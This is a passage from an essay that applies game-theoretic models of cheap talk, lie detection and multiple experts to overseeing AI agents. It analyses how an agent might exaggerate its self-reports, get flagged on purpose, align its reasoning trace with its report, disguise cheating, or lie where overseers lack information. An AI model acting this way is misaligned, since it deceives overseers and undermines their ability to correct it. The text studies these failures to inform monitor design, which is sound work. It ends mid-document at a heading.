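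At a prior of 0.5 in that example, the same formulas predict that the sender tells the truth about 86% of the time. This has little to do with honesty, because true statements and lies each fool the receiver a quarter of the time. He reverses the message after five alarms in six, so a false alarm on a true statement usually leads him to the wrong answer. Pawlick and colleagues also show that when the receiver gains equally from either correct guess, detectors that flag freely produce mostly true messages, while those that flag sparingly produce mostly false ones. A model that shares some interests with its overseer should do better than this sender, so the game is best read as a worst case.

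### Detection without a penalty

A false claim of "I am aligned" is hard to deter because, if it is flagged, the overseer will at worst conclude what she would have concluded from an admission. When the question is one of degree, such as how much of a job an agent got right, she can draw a wider range of conclusions. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) adds lie detection to a game with Crawford and Sobel's kind of bias. The sender names an exact state, and the receiver detects a false claim with probability d. The detector never flags a true claim, and lying carries no penalty from outside the game.

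Suppose the coding agent reports the exact share of the job it got right, and the overseer believes every unflagged report. If the monitor flags a report below 0.5, she concludes that the whole job was right and accepts all of it. If it flags a higher report, she concludes that everything failed and accepts nothing. A lie is now a gamble between the share the agent claimed and a response at least 0.5 away from it. Even the agent best placed to take that gamble loses at least d(1 − d)/4 on average, while honesty costs it b². No agent gains by lying if

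d(1 − d)/4 ≥ b²

Balbuzanov derives the exact range of detection rates for which this holds. At a bias of 0.12, the range is 0.061 to 0.939, and a different choice of responses extends the upper limit to 0.974.

| Bias b | Lowest detection rate for full revelation | Highest rate below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.998 |
| 0.12 | 0.061 | 0.974 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.873 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

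A monitor that catches one lie in sixteen can support exact reports at a bias where cheap talk alone supports only "low" and "high". Full revelation also passes the strong version of announcement-proofness, a test that babbling and the two-interval equilibrium both fail without a monitor. An announcement that lumps several states together leads to an action between them, and the agent with the highest of those states would rather have the overseer know its exact state.

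The upper limit exists because an agent can get caught on purpose. Suppose the monitor catches 99% of lies, and an agent got 0.88 of the job right, so it wants the overseer to accept everything. It reports 0.10, the monitor almost certainly flags the report, and the overseer accepts everything. She can't fix this by accepting little when a low report is flagged, because an agent that got nothing right could then claim 0.12 without risk. Full revelation returns if detection is certain. It also holds at every detection rate above the lower limit if the agent can report ranges as well as exact figures.

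This result depends heavily on the absence of false alarms. When every agent is honest and the detector never errs, no flags occur, so the overseer may believe anything about a flagged claim, including that a flagged "0.30" came from a perfect job. If the detector instead flags one true report in a thousand, a flagged "0.30" comes from an honest agent at 0.30, and by Bayes' rule the overseer must accept 0.30 whether or not it is flagged. She would respond the same way to a false claim of 0.30, so the deterrent disappears. Partial honesty may survive, as in the mixed equilibrium above, but exact reporting does not.

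Better detection does not always make lies rarer. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, the sender commits in advance to a policy for what to say in each situation, and it lies more as detection improves. While detection is weak, the extra lying exactly offsets any improvement, so neither side's payoff changes. Once detection is strong enough, further improvements help the receiver and hurt the sender. The result depends on the sender's ability to commit, which the coding agent in the earlier examples lacks. It is still a reason not to judge a monitor by how often it catches lies, since the number of lies may have grown.

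### Penalties that grow with the lie

An overseer who audits reports at random and punishes larger falsehoods more heavily imposes an expected loss on anyone who lies. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender who bears such a loss regardless of how the receiver responds. The loss could come from audits with penalties, the effort of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. It is smallest for a true statement and grows at an increasing rate with the size of the lie. A parameter k scales the loss.

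Nearly every sender still exaggerates in the equilibria that Kartik describes, but the receiver knows this and corrects for it, so a sender who stopped exaggerating would lead her to underestimate the state. Low types reveal themselves exactly, while high types share the highest messages. Because the scale has a top, no lying cost makes every type reveal itself, although reports approach the truth as the cost parameter k grows.

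The coding agent shows how the cost stops the race between exaggeration and discounting. Let a report that overstates the work by e cost the agent ke². Claiming a little more raises the overseer's acceptance by the same amount, which is worth 2b per unit to the agent, and costs it 2ke per unit. The two balance at

e = b/k

With b = 0.12 and k = 2, exaggeration settles at about 0.06. An agent that got 0.30 of the job right claims 0.36, and the overseer accepts 0.30. Agents that got almost none of the job right exaggerate less, and those that got more than about 0.91 of it right all claim a perfect job. The overseer's average loss falls from 0.0352 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium to less than 0.0001.

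Almost every report that produces this gain is false, so a monitor that counted false statements would show a collapse in honesty. The commitment problem also returns, because the overseer has to keep punishing exaggerations that no longer mislead her.

Penalties for making false statements and penalties for creating false beliefs can have opposite effects. *Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023) defines a message as deceptive if it induces a belief different from the one the receiver should have held in the true state. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) compares a cost of deception with a cost of lying when the available language describes the truth imperfectly. Suppose an agent must report the share of tests that pass, but knows that the tests overlook a serious fault. If the overseer punishes any departure from the test score, the agent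 reports that score even though it is misleading. If she punishes misleading reports, the agent has reason to adjust its report for what the tests missed.

Bertomeu and Cheynel find that a higher lying cost reduces exaggeration but makes the report less informative, because the report contains more of the language's own error. A higher deception cost makes the report both more informative and more exaggerated. They also find that as the lying cost approaches zero without reaching it, the message becomes fully revealing, but exaggeration and the sender's costs grow without limit. They suggest that in practice such a sender would refuse to communicate. Penalties aimed at messages that are both untrue and misleading avoid this, and can sustain full revelation without imposing costs on the sender.

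Their model assumes bell-shaped uncertainty, linear reporting strategies and messages with no upper bound, so it can't be used to make exact predictions about AI monitors. But it suggests that a probe trained to detect literally false statements might lead an AI to give reports that pass the probe but leave out what the overseer most needs to know.

### Cross-checking a sender that wants to seem honest

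The overseer does not need a formal penalty if the sender cares about looking honest. In *Informal communication*, Olszewski (2004) studies a sender with this concern and a receiver who has private information of her own. If the concern is strong enough, the sender reveals its information in the only equilibrium, which rules out babbling (sending uninformative messages).

Suppose an agent ran ten tests, three of which failed, and its overseer has already checked two of the ten at random. The agent does not know which two. If it reports that all ten passed, the chance that the overseer has checked at least one of the failures is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. An honest report carries no such risk. Two checks can therefore discourage the agent from lying about any of the ten tests, if it wants to avoid being caught.

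Olszewski adds that the receiver may have to ask for information that is irrelevant to her decision. For example, an overseer might ask about files she has already read to see whether the answers match. The argument depends on an assumption about the sender's motives. A misaligned model could highly value seeming honest because its freedom depends on it, but it would have reason to avoid detectable lies in particular, and could still lie where it knew the overseer had no information.

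Uncertainty about what the overseer knows can also lead a sender to be honest, even if it has no concern for its reputation. According to Moreno de Barreda, the sender and receiver in a model by Watson (1996) hold complementary information, and a sender unsure which action would suit it best prefers to tell the truth. In her own model, the receiver gets a noisy signal of what the sender already knows, and this extra information can reduce communication.

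### A second sender as a check on the first

An overseer can learn more from two reports than from one, even if the reviewing model is biased too. Suppose that the coding agent and the reviewer both have perfect information about the quality of the work, and both are biased toward getting her to accept too much of it. If she believes the lower of their two reports, neither can gain by exaggerating while the other is honest, and understating the quality would only make her accept less.

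This arrangement fails if either model sometimes makes a mistake. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) shows that when the state is a single number, two biased senders will never fully and truthfully reveal it if there is even a very small chance of error. Disagreements then have innocent causes, so the overseer should give some weight to both reports, and each sender can gain by slanting its own. The overseer could deter this by threatening a decision that is bad for everyone whenever the reports differ, but she would not want to carry out the threat.

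With two things to report, the senders can check each other without any such threat. Let x be a score for how well the code works and y a score for its documentation. Suppose the agent would most like the overseer to overrate x by 0.2 and get y right, while the reviewer would like her to overrate both by 0.2. She asks the agent for the total, x + y, and the reviewer for x alone, then subtracts to find y.

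If the reviewer reports x honestly, a false total from the agent can only distort y, which the agent wants her to get right. If the agent reports the total honestly, then a reviewer that adds δ to x also takes δ off y. Its loss is

(δ − 0.2)² + (−δ − 0.2)² = 2δ² + 0.08

which is smallest at δ = 0. The reviewer does want her to overrate x, but the loss on y cancels the gain. Both therefore tell the truth, however large the biases are. The published version, Battaglini (2002), states that with more than one dimension and more than one sender, full revelation is generically possible even when the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large.

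The construction requires that both senders know the state, that the overseer know the direction of each bias, and that these directions differ. It would fail if the agent wanted her to overrate x by 0.2, the reviewer wanted her to overrate it by 0.3, and neither had a bias about y. Two models with similar training may well have biases like these. When the directions differ, small errors do no harm, because the two answers concern different quantities and so cannot contradict each other.

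*Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) models two senders with opposed interests who both know the true state. Each faces a penalty that grows with the size of their lie, whatever the receiver decides. The receiver chooses between two options, such as accepting or rejecting a piece of work. Some misreporting occurs in every equilibrium, but in some equilibria the receiver always makes the choice she would make with full information, because she only needs to know which side of a threshold the work falls on.

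Those efficient equilibria require the receiver's beliefs to jump implausibly after an unexpected pair of reports. Vaccari shows that they fail two standard robustness tests, including the small-error test that Battaglini used. In the equilibria that pass these tests, each sender tells the truth with some probability and misreports otherwise, so the receiver sometimes learns the exact state and sometimes has to choose between conflicting recommendations. If the two senders are evenly matched, she follows the more extreme report.

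For very good or very bad work, both senders always tell the truth, because the lie needed to change the decision would hurt them more than the changed decision would benefit them. They misreport mostly near the threshold, where the overseer also loses least by choosing wrongly.

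## The case that a monitor makes the report less informative

Even a monitor that carries no penalty changes how an overseer responds to a claim, and this can remove the agent's reason to be honest. Without a monitor, the coding agent with a bias of 0.12 reports "low" when the quality of its work is below 0.26 and "high" when it is above, and the overseer responds with 0.13 or 0.63. At a quality of 0.20, the agent admits to poor work only because 0.63 is further above its ideal response of 0.32 than 0.13 is below it.

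Now suppose the overseer has a check that shows whether more than half of the job is right, and the agent knows she has it. If the check shows that the state is below 0.5 and the agent says "high", she concludes that the state is between 0.26 and 0.5, and accepts 0.38. For the agent at 0.20, that is only 0.06 above its ideal, while the answer to "low" is 0.19 below it. So it says "high", as does every other agent above 0.135. The agent can exaggerate safely because the check lowers the overseer's response to roughly what the agent wanted.

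Once both sides adjust, the report adds only about 0.14 bits to the check, compared with the 0.83 bits it provided on its own. Two intervals must now fit into each half of the original range, and one must still be 0.48 longer than the other, so the boundary is at 0.01 in the lower half and 0.51 in the upper half. Halving the range while the bias stays the same is equivalent to doubling the bias to 0.24, just below the 0.25 at which only babbling remains.

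The overseer's average loss still falls, from 0.0352 to 0.0196, almost entirely because of the check. This example simplifies a model by Lai (2014), in which only the receiver knows where the dividing line is. According to Moreno de Barreda, Lai found that the expert becomes less willing to provide information but that the receiver always benefits on average. Moreno de Barreda's paper shows that the receiver can end up worse off.

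### An overseer who loses by having a second source

In Moreno de Barreda's example, the state is 0, ½ or 1 with equal probability, and the sender wants an action ⅓ above the state. The state could represent whether an agent got none, half or all of a job right. Each side loses the square of the distance between the action taken and its ideal action.

Suppose first that the overseer has no other source. Full honesty is impossible, because an agent at 0 has an ideal of ⅓ and would rather be taken for ½ than for 0. In the most informative equilibrium, the agent reveals state 0 and sends one shared message for ½ and 1, to which the overseer responds with ¾. An agent at 0 would lose 0.174 by sending the shared message and only 0.111 by telling the truth, so it tells the truth. The overseer makes no error in state 0 and is off by ¼ in the other two, so her expected payoff is −1/24, or about −0.042.

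Suppose she also receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The columns show how often each state produces each signal.

| Signal | State 0 | State ½ | State 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0 |
| ½ | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Consider an agent at 0 that sends the message meant for ½ and 1. With probability 0.7 the overseer's signal is 0. State 1 never produces that signal, so she concludes that the state is ½ and chooses ½. With probability 0.3 her signal is ½, which favours state ½ over state 1 by seven to three, and she chooses 0.65. The agent's expected payoff from the lie is

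−[ 0.7(½ − ⅓)² + 0.3(0.65 − ⅓)² ] ≈ −0.050

Telling the truth still gives the AI −0.111, so it lies. No informative equilibrium remains, so the overseer has to rely on her signal alone. She chooses about 0.09, 0.5 or 0.91, depending on which of the three signals she sees. Her expected payoff is −6/85, or about −0.071, which is worse than the −0.042 she got with no signal.

The overseer is worse off because the agent anticipates the signal. If the agent had kept separating state 0 from the others, the signal would have raised her payoff to about −0.028. The paper does not give this figure, but it follows from the example.

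### The information effect and the risk effect

Moreno de Barreda distinguishes two effects on the agent. The information effect is that a better-informed overseer chooses actions closer to the truth on average. If the agent has exaggerated, this usually also brings her actions closer to what the agent wants, so exaggerating becomes more attractive. The risk effect works in the other direction, because the agent no longer knows exactly how she will respond and squared losses make it averse to that uncertainty. Her own signal can change her action more when the message is vague, so this effect favours precise messages.

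In the three-state example, the signal lowers the overseer's average response to the lie from 0.75 to 0.545. This cuts the agent's loss from 0.174 to 0.045, and the uncertainty adds back only 0.005.

An example with states again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a bias of exactly ¼ shows why the information effect wins more generally. An agent that got nothing right has an ideal of 0.25. If it admits this, the overseer chooses 0, and if it sends the same message as everyone else, she chooses ½. Both are 0.25 from its ideal, so without a signal it is indifferent. A signal changes nothing after an admission, because she already knows the state. After the shared message, a signal mostly moves her choice from ½ towards 0, and every action between those two is at least as close to the agent's ideal as either end. Only an unusually wrong signal moves her choice above ½. The agent therefore strictly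 prefers sending the shared message to admitting failure.

By continuity, the same is true of biases slightly below ¼, where the agent would have revealed something to an uninformed overseer. Moreno de Barreda proves that every signal of the kind she studies (with errors symmetric around the truth) ends communication for some range of biases below ¼. She also proves that for any positive bias, however small, a sufficiently precise signal ends communication.

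For one simple kind of signal, the point of collapse is easy to find. Suppose a monitor scores the coding agent's work with an error of up to δ in either direction, all errors being equally likely, and δ is at most ½. If every agent sends the same message, an agent that got nothing right faces a response anywhere between 0 and δ with equal chances. Its expected loss is δ²/12 + (δ/2 − b)², while admitting failure costs it b². Hiding is better when

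δ < 3b

At a bias of 0.12, the report becomes uninformative once the largest error is below 0.36. The figures below apply Moreno de Barreda's model to this case but do not come from her paper.

| Largest error δ | Boundary between "low" and "high" | Bits in the report alone | Overseer's loss | Her loss if she ignored the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.0352 | 0.0833 |
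| 1 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.0324 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.0304 | 0.0417 |
| 0.36 | none | 0 | 0.0276 | 0.0276 |
| 0.2 | none | 0 | 0.0107 | 0.0107 |

As the monitor improves, the overseer learns less from the report, yet her loss falls in every row. Evidence that a monitor makes the report less informative therefore does not establish that it leaves the overseer worse informed.

Adding a signal can make the report coarser and leave the overseer worse off overall. Moreno de Barreda works out a case with a bias of 0.05 and a signal whose errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.3. Without the signal, the agent divides the states at 0.133 and 0.467. With it, the boundaries fall to 0.086 and 0.39, which lengthens the top interval, already the longest. The coarser report increases the overseer's loss by 0.0054, and the signal reduces it by only 0.0051. A signal of this type helps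 her only if its standard deviation is below about 0.17. But the net harm here is about 2% of her original loss, much less than in the three-state example.

### Messages that matter only in a disagreement

Ishida and Shimizu (2009), in *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver*, reach a starker result with a different argument. In their model, the receiver chooses between two actions, and neither side knows the state for certain. Suppose a change to a program is equally likely to be sound or faulty. The agent's assessment is right 90% of the time, and the overseer decides whether to ship the change or hold it back. Each side gets 1 if the decision is correct. The agent gets an extra 0.1 whenever the overseer ships the change, and the overseer gets an extra 0.1 whenever she holds it back.

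If the overseer has no check of her own, the agent is honest. When it sees a fault, reporting the fault gives it 0.9, since holding is correct with that probability. Claiming the change is sound gives it only 0.2, which is 0.1 for the chance that shipping is correct plus the extra 0.1.

If she now has a check that is right 89% of the time, she holds the change when the agent and the check both find a fault, whatever the agent reports. The report can affect her decision only when the check shows no fault, so the agent should choose its report as if that were the case. The two assessments then nearly cancel, and the chance of a fault is about 53%. Holding is worth 0.53 to the agent and shipping is worth 0.47 + 0.1 = 0.57, so it reports that the change is sound.

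The overseer's check has removed the agent's main reason not to lie. She overrules the agent when its lie would probably have done harm, so the lie affects her decision only in close cases, where even a small bias determines which choice the agent prefers. If both assessments are equally accurate, the chance of a fault after a disagreement is exactly one half, and any positive bias is enough to make the agent lie. Ishida and Shimizu show that no fully informative equilibrium then exists, however small the bias. Mixed strategies, in which the agent tells the truth only some of the time, do not restore any communication in this example.

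With the numbers above, honest reporting remains possible until the overseer's check is right about 88% of the time, so the problem arises only when she hardly needs the report. Losing the report at that point lowers her rate of correct decisions from 90% to 89%. The result depends on her having only two options. Ishida and Shimizu note that if she could choose any degree of acceptance while the signals stayed discrete, truthful reporting would always be possible with a small enough bias.

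### What a very weak signal can do

*Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) shows that, when the sender's preferences do not depend on the state, an almost uninformative signal can be harmless or can abruptly remove the sender's best equilibrium. By contrast, both earlier results suggest that a poor monitor should do little damage, because the report deteriorates gradually in one and survives until a high threshold in the other.

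In a repair version of their first example, an agent knows which of two plans, A or B, is right. The overseer initially thinks each plan is equally likely to be right, and adopts one only if she is at least 60% sure of it. Whichever plan is right, the agent values A at 3, B at 4 and no repair at 1. In its best equilibrium, the agent always says "B" when B is right, and also says "B" two thirds of the time when A is right. "B" is then true exactly 60% of the time, so the overseer is indifferent between adopting B and making no repair. She adopts B in two cases out of three, which gives the agent an average of 3, the same as it gets by saying "A".

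Suppose she also has a signal that is right 60% of the time. The agent must now make "B" believable even when her signal points to A, so it has to make the false claim less often. By the formulas of Arieli and colleagues, it falsely says "B" in only four ninths of the cases where A is right. Its payoff stays at 3 when A is right and rises to 3.33 when B is right, because her signal then tends to support its claim. The monitor makes the report more truthful and also benefits the agent. As the signal's accuracy falls towards 50%, the agent's payoff falls smoothly back to 3.

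The second example adds a drastic version of plan A, which the overseer prefers if she is at least 80% sure that A is right, and which is worth 0 to the agent. To avoid it, the agent must keep her less than fully convinced after "A", so it must sometimes say "A" when B is right. It then uses both messages in both states, so it must be indifferent between them in each state. Without a signal this is easy, because the overseer's response to a message doesn't depend on which plan is right. With a signal, "B" is more likely to succeed when B is right, so the agent cannot be indifferent in both states and still earn 3, however weak the signal is.

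Arieli and colleagues prove that the sender can still get its best payoff under weak signals only if it could get that payoff without communicating, or if one of its messages fully reveals a state. The earlier job-assignment example meets the second condition, because the message "small" is always true there.

The second example does not show that the overseer learns less. For a signal that is equally accurate in both states, Arieli and colleagues construct another equilibrium, worth 2 to the sender. When the signal is very weak, the sender's messages in that equilibrium still leave the receiver about 80% sure of A or about 60% sure of B, which is roughly as informative as before. The weak signal removes the sender's advantage. They also show that this sudden loss does not occur if the sender can commit to a reporting policy in advance. An AI model whose training had fixed its reporting habits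 might be closer to that case than to cheap talk.

### Signals that make honesty easier

The objection so far applies to a monitor that gives the overseer roughly the same information as the report would have. Moreno de Barreda limits her claim to information that substitutes for the sender's. She sees no conflict with the earlier results of Seidmann, in whose work senders rank gambles differently, or Watson, in whose work the sender and receiver have complementary information.

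A simple case shows how Watson's kind of information can work. Suppose an agent wrote code for one of two versions of a library, and only the overseer knows which version the server runs. She asks the agent which version it used and accepts the code if the answer matches the server's version. The agent wants her to accept, but as far as it knows, either answer has a half chance of success. Lying doesn't improve its chances, and a lie that succeeds leads to a crash. If a crash would leave the agent at all worse off, it does best to tell the truth. The overseer's information also makes the report more useful, since without it she couldn't tell whether the version the agent reported was the right one.

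Even information about the same quantity can help communication if its errors take a certain form. *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2012) studies a signal that is exactly right with probability q and otherwise completely random, where the receiver cannot tell which. A log search that sometimes returns the record of a different session would behave like this.

The coding agent at 0.26 was indifferent between "low" and "high". Suppose q is 0.5 and the overseer happens to have the right record, which shows 0.26. If the agent says "low", the record is consistent with its claim, so she gives it weight and raises her acceptance from 0.13 to about 0.23. This helps the agent, whose ideal is 0.38. If the agent says "high", the record falls outside the range it claimed. Because she expects honest reports, she concludes that the record belongs to another session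 and accepts 0.63 as before. She no longer corrects the exaggeration, and the honest report gets a better response than it used to.

The agent at 0.26 now prefers to say "low", and Ishida and Shimizu's conditions allow the boundary to rise to about 0.32. This divides the states more evenly, which makes the report more informative and reduces the overseer's loss from 0.0352 to about 0.020. At a bias of 0.25, where cheap talk alone conveys nothing, any positive q makes an informative equilibrium possible. Ishida and Shimizu show that the report improves steadily with q while q is small. For large biases, it becomes less informative again as q approaches 1.

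This example and Moreno de Barreda's have the same preferences and spread of states, but their signals have different kinds of error. Her signal is usually near the truth, so it pulls an exaggerated claim back towards the truth. The 2012 signal is either correct or irrelevant, so an overseer who trusts the report discards the signal when the two conflict. A monitor's average accuracy score would not show which kind of error it makes.

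### Committing not to look

When a signal lowers the overseer's payoff overall, she would do better to promise in advance not to use it. In the three-state example, an agent that believed the promise would reveal state 0 again, and her payoff would rise from −0.071 back to −0.042. But the promise is hard to keep, because once the report has arrived, its content can no longer change, and looking at the signal can only improve her decision. An agent that foresees this will not rely on the promise.

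Making the signal expensive does not solve the problem and can worsen it. Moreno de Barreda considers an overseer who decides whether to pay for a signal after reading the report. At some prices, she pays only after a vague claim of good work, because a precise admission of poor work leaves her little to learn. An agent near the boundary between the two messages benefits when she buys the signal, but can now get her to buy it only by exaggerating. When the agent's bias is between 1/12 and ¼, the report is then less informative than if the signal were free. Auditing only the reports that claim success could have this effect if the audits lead to corrections but carry no penalties.

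A second model's review raises a different issue from a probe or a test if the reviewer has its own stake in the decision, because it is then closer to another expert than to a signal the receiver observes herself. In the models with several experts that Moreno de Barreda surveys, an equilibrium always exists in which the receiver listens to one expert and ignores the rest, so consulting more of them need not hurt her. She cannot ignore her own signal, because doing so would be irrational. A reviewing model that simply scores the work is closer to such a signal.

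AI developers may find it easier to keep such a promise than a human adviser's client would, because they can write software that withholds a monitor's output from whoever acts on the report, or releases it only for later audits. But a monitor that might reveal sabotage is worth much more than a small gain in average accuracy, so an overseer would rarely want to switch it off to improve self-reports.

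### Where AI oversight fits these models

The argument applies best when a monitor measures the same thing as the report and the overseer uses it only to correct her estimate. Test results, execution logs and a second model's grading of the code can all be used this way. If an agent reports only an overall estimate of how well it did, and the overseer adjusts that estimate using a test score, Moreno de Barreda's model describes the situation fairly closely.

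This argument fits a deception probe less well. Such a probe is meant to respond to whether the model is making a statement it represents as false, so its score depends on what the model says, whereas the signals in this literature depend only on the state, not on whether the sender lies. A probe that detects lies and triggers a penalty belongs with the arguments for deterrence, as does Olszewski's sender, who wants to seem honest. The same monitor can have both effects. A log that corrects an inflated claim reduces the claim's consequences, unless the overseer also penalises the agent for making it.

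The models also assume that the sender knows the signal exists and how accurate it is. If the agent in the three-state example did not know about the signal, it would keep admitting to state 0, and the overseer would receive −0.028, her best outcome. But hiding the signal might not prevent exaggeration if rewards during training already depended on the corrected estimate, because a model could learn to exaggerate without explicitly knowing about the monitor.

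The sender's attitude to risk matters too, and no one has a reason to think that squared losses describe a language model. Moreno de Barreda gives an example of a sender much more averse to large errors, whose loss grows as the sixth power of the error. At a bias of ¼, adding a signal then makes a little communication possible where none was before. She expects a sender more tolerant of risk to reveal even less than in her main results.

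An agent often knows things that no score of the finished work would show, such as which shortcuts it considered, which instructions it found ambiguous, or which file it never opened. The information effect is weak here, because a monitor cannot make the overseer's beliefs more accurate about something it does not measure. An overseer with a good test suite would therefore learn more by asking the agent about these things than by asking how much of the job it got right.

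## The case that one sender can align its story across channels

Because an agent writes its own account of the shortcuts it took and the files it didn't open, an overseer may want to compare that account with something else before relying on it. The agent also writes its reasoning trace, which is the obvious candidate for comparison. If it can write whatever it likes in both without penalty, it can make them agree, and the overseer learns nothing from the comparison that she couldn't have learned from the account alone.

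### Two messages from one sender

Suppose the agent sends a report r and a trace z, and the overseer reads both before acting. The two care about the state and the overseer's action, but not about the words themselves. The pair (r, z) is then a single message from a larger vocabulary. With ten possible reports and ten possible traces, the agent chooses one of a hundred messages.

The larger vocabulary makes no new outcome possible if the report already has enough words, meaning one for each response that the overseer makes in equilibrium. The proof is short:

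- Take any equilibrium of the game with both channels, and assign a word in the report to each response that the agent's messages bring about.
- Let the agent drop the trace and say the word for the response it would have received. It has no new responses to choose from, so it has no reason to change its choice.
- Each word now covers every pair of messages that led to the same response. That response was best for the overseer after each of those pairs, so it is still best when she knows only that the agent would have sent one of them. She treats any unused word as one of the words in use.
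- Conversely, every equilibrium with the report alone survives when the overseer adds the trace, because the agent can write the same trace in every state and she can ignore it.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989) note in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that, in their game with two possible states, any vocabulary of at least two messages gives the same outcomes as long as nobody randomises.

The same holds for the coding agent with a bias of 0.12. If it can write "low" or "high" in both its trace and its report, it has four combinations to choose from, but they still support only two different responses from the overseer, because three intervals do not fit at that bias. A report in ordinary prose already allows enough distinct messages, and a trace would help only if the report allowed too few. For example, at a bias of 0.04 the agent could credibly distinguish four levels of quality, so an overseer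 who had allowed it only "pass" or "fail" would gain from adding a second pass/fail field.

Agreement between two such channels is therefore not evidence, and an overseer who counts it as evidence will be overconfident. Suppose she is 80% sure that the agent followed its instructions, and that a source supports this claim 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. Support from one source raises her confidence to 92.3%, and support from a second, independent source raises it to 97.3%. If the second source only copies the first, her confidence should stay at 92.3%. If she treats the copy as independent, she will put the chance that the claim is false at 2.7% instead of 7.7%.

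A sender may not align its story perfectly, in which case comparing its accounts is useful mainly because it might expose contradictions. If a lying agent's two accounts clash one time in ten and an honest agent's never do, a clash proves the agent is lying, while agreement raises an overseer's confidence that the agent is honest only from 80% to 81.6%.

### Where the equivalence fails

The proof assumes that the agent chooses both messages, knows that the overseer reads both, cares about them only because they affect her response, and can rely on both arriving as sent. Real oversight channels often violate at least one of these assumptions.

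A probe is the clearest exception, because the agent does not write the score. Suppose a probe flags 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones. If a lying agent and an honest agent send the same report, the liar has a 20% chance of a clean score and the honest agent has a 95% chance. An overseer who was 80% confident that the report was true would become 95% confident after seeing a clean score. The lying agent would need some control over its activations to remove the difference in scores.

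The agent can falsify other channels, but only at a loss to itself. Vaccari (2022), in *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, defines a sender's reach as the report at which the loss from lying equals what the sender could gain. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to an agent, and it loses 0.25 fabricating supporting detail for each 0.1 by which it overstates its work. Its reach is then 0.4 above the truth. If the overseer wants to accept only work that scores above 0.5, a documented score above 0.9 is enough to accept it, since an agent with worse work would lose more by faking that score than it would gain. Vaccari's earlier model, in which two opposed senders both lose by lying, has no babbling equilibrium, where reports would carry no information.

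Falsifying a reasoning trace can hurt a model's performance because the model also needs the trace to solve the task. Suppose an honest attempt at a coding problem succeeds 60% of the time. Cheating would succeed 90% of the time if the model could plan it openly in the trace, but only 50% if the trace had to read like honest work. If the overseer rejects any cheating she finds in the trace, the model does best by working honestly, so the trace can provide evidence separate from the model's report. On an easier problem, where the model could work out the cheat without writing anything down, a disguised cheat might also succeed 90% of the time. The trace would then be no harder to falsify than the report and might add no evidence beyond it.

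If the model doesn't know that anyone reads the trace, it has no reason to fit the trace to its report, so a match between them is real evidence. But it has reason to align the two if it suspects someone is reading, even if nobody is. An overseer who visibly acts on the trace every time gives it grounds for that suspicion.

Developers can also ask a model for a confession, a second output that reports where its main answer fell short, and reward it only for honesty. Suppose an honest confession receives a reward of 1 and a false one receives nothing. If the overseer also uses the confession to grade the main answer, admitting a failure lowers the model's reward for that answer by c. The model then admits the failure only when c is at most 1. If the overseer grades the two outputs separately, c is zero and the model has no reason to lie. A confession that reports no failure is then some evidence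 of good work, because a model that had failed would have received more reward for admitting it, even though that contradicted its main answer.

Noise can break the equivalence and benefit both sides. At a bias of 0.25, the coding agent's report is useless without noise. Suppose an automated summariser relays the agent's reports to the overseer and turns one "high" in ten into "low". Saying "low" now harms the agent less, because some of the "low" messages the overseer receives come from good work. In equilibrium, the agent says "low" when its state is below 1/6, and the overseer accepts 0.25 after "low" and 0.583 after "high". An agent at 1/6 has an ideal of 0.417, exactly halfway between those two values. The overseer's average loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0625, and the agent gains by the same amount.

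Moreno de Barreda cites Blume and colleagues (2007), who found that adding noise to messages can almost always make both sides better off, and Goltsman and colleagues (2009), who found that a mediator should garble what it passes on. The benefit disappears if the overseer also receives the agent's original message.

### A reviewer with the same bias

A second model's report comes from another sender, so the equivalence argument does not apply to it directly, but the report can still add no information. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision-maker who consults two perfectly informed, biased experts one after the other, and show that no equilibrium reveals all the experts' information. According to Moreno de Barreda's summary of the result, if the experts have similar biases, the decision-maker can do no better than to ignore the more biased one.

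The earlier rule of believing the lower of two reports can fail if the reviewer reads the agent's report before writing its own. Suppose the true state is 0.20, the agent's bias is 0.12 and the reviewer's is 0.15. The agent reports its ideal, 0.32. The reviewer's ideal is 0.35, so it has no reason to correct the claim downwards, and it confirms 0.32. The lower of the two reports is now the less biased model's ideal, which leaves the overseer in the same position as with one sender.

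A reviewer cannot usefully add detail either. Suppose the agent says only "high" or "low", with the boundary at 0.26. A reviewer with a bias of 0.15 would divide the "high" cases at 0.33, and the overseer would accept 0.295 of the work in the lower group. An agent at 0.20 has an ideal of 0.32, so it much prefers 0.295 to the 0.13 it gets by admitting to poor work. It therefore says "high" and relies on the reviewer to correct the exaggeration. Once both models adjust, the middle interval must be 0.48 longer than the bottom one and the top interval 0.60 longer than the middle one, so three intervals do not fit.

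Reviews of AI work often follow this order, since a reviewing model usually reads what the agent wrote. But the result does not apply to a reviewer with no stake in the decision, and it assumes that both experts know everything. Moreno de Barreda cites Austen-Smith (1993), who studied a legislature that can consult two imperfectly informed committees. Each committee reveals less when the legislature consults both, but together they tell it more than one would alone.

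Senders with opposed biases are more useful. *Monotonic Cheap Talk* (Lu 2018, preliminary draft) considers equilibria in which the receiver's action rises with each sender's message. In these equilibria, the senders most biased towards high actions are informative when the receiver wants a low one, and those most biased towards low actions are informative when the receiver wants a high one. An overseer would learn about bad work from a model biased towards acceptance, and about good work from a critic biased towards rejection. None of these equilibria achieves full revelation.

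### Senders who can agree beforehand

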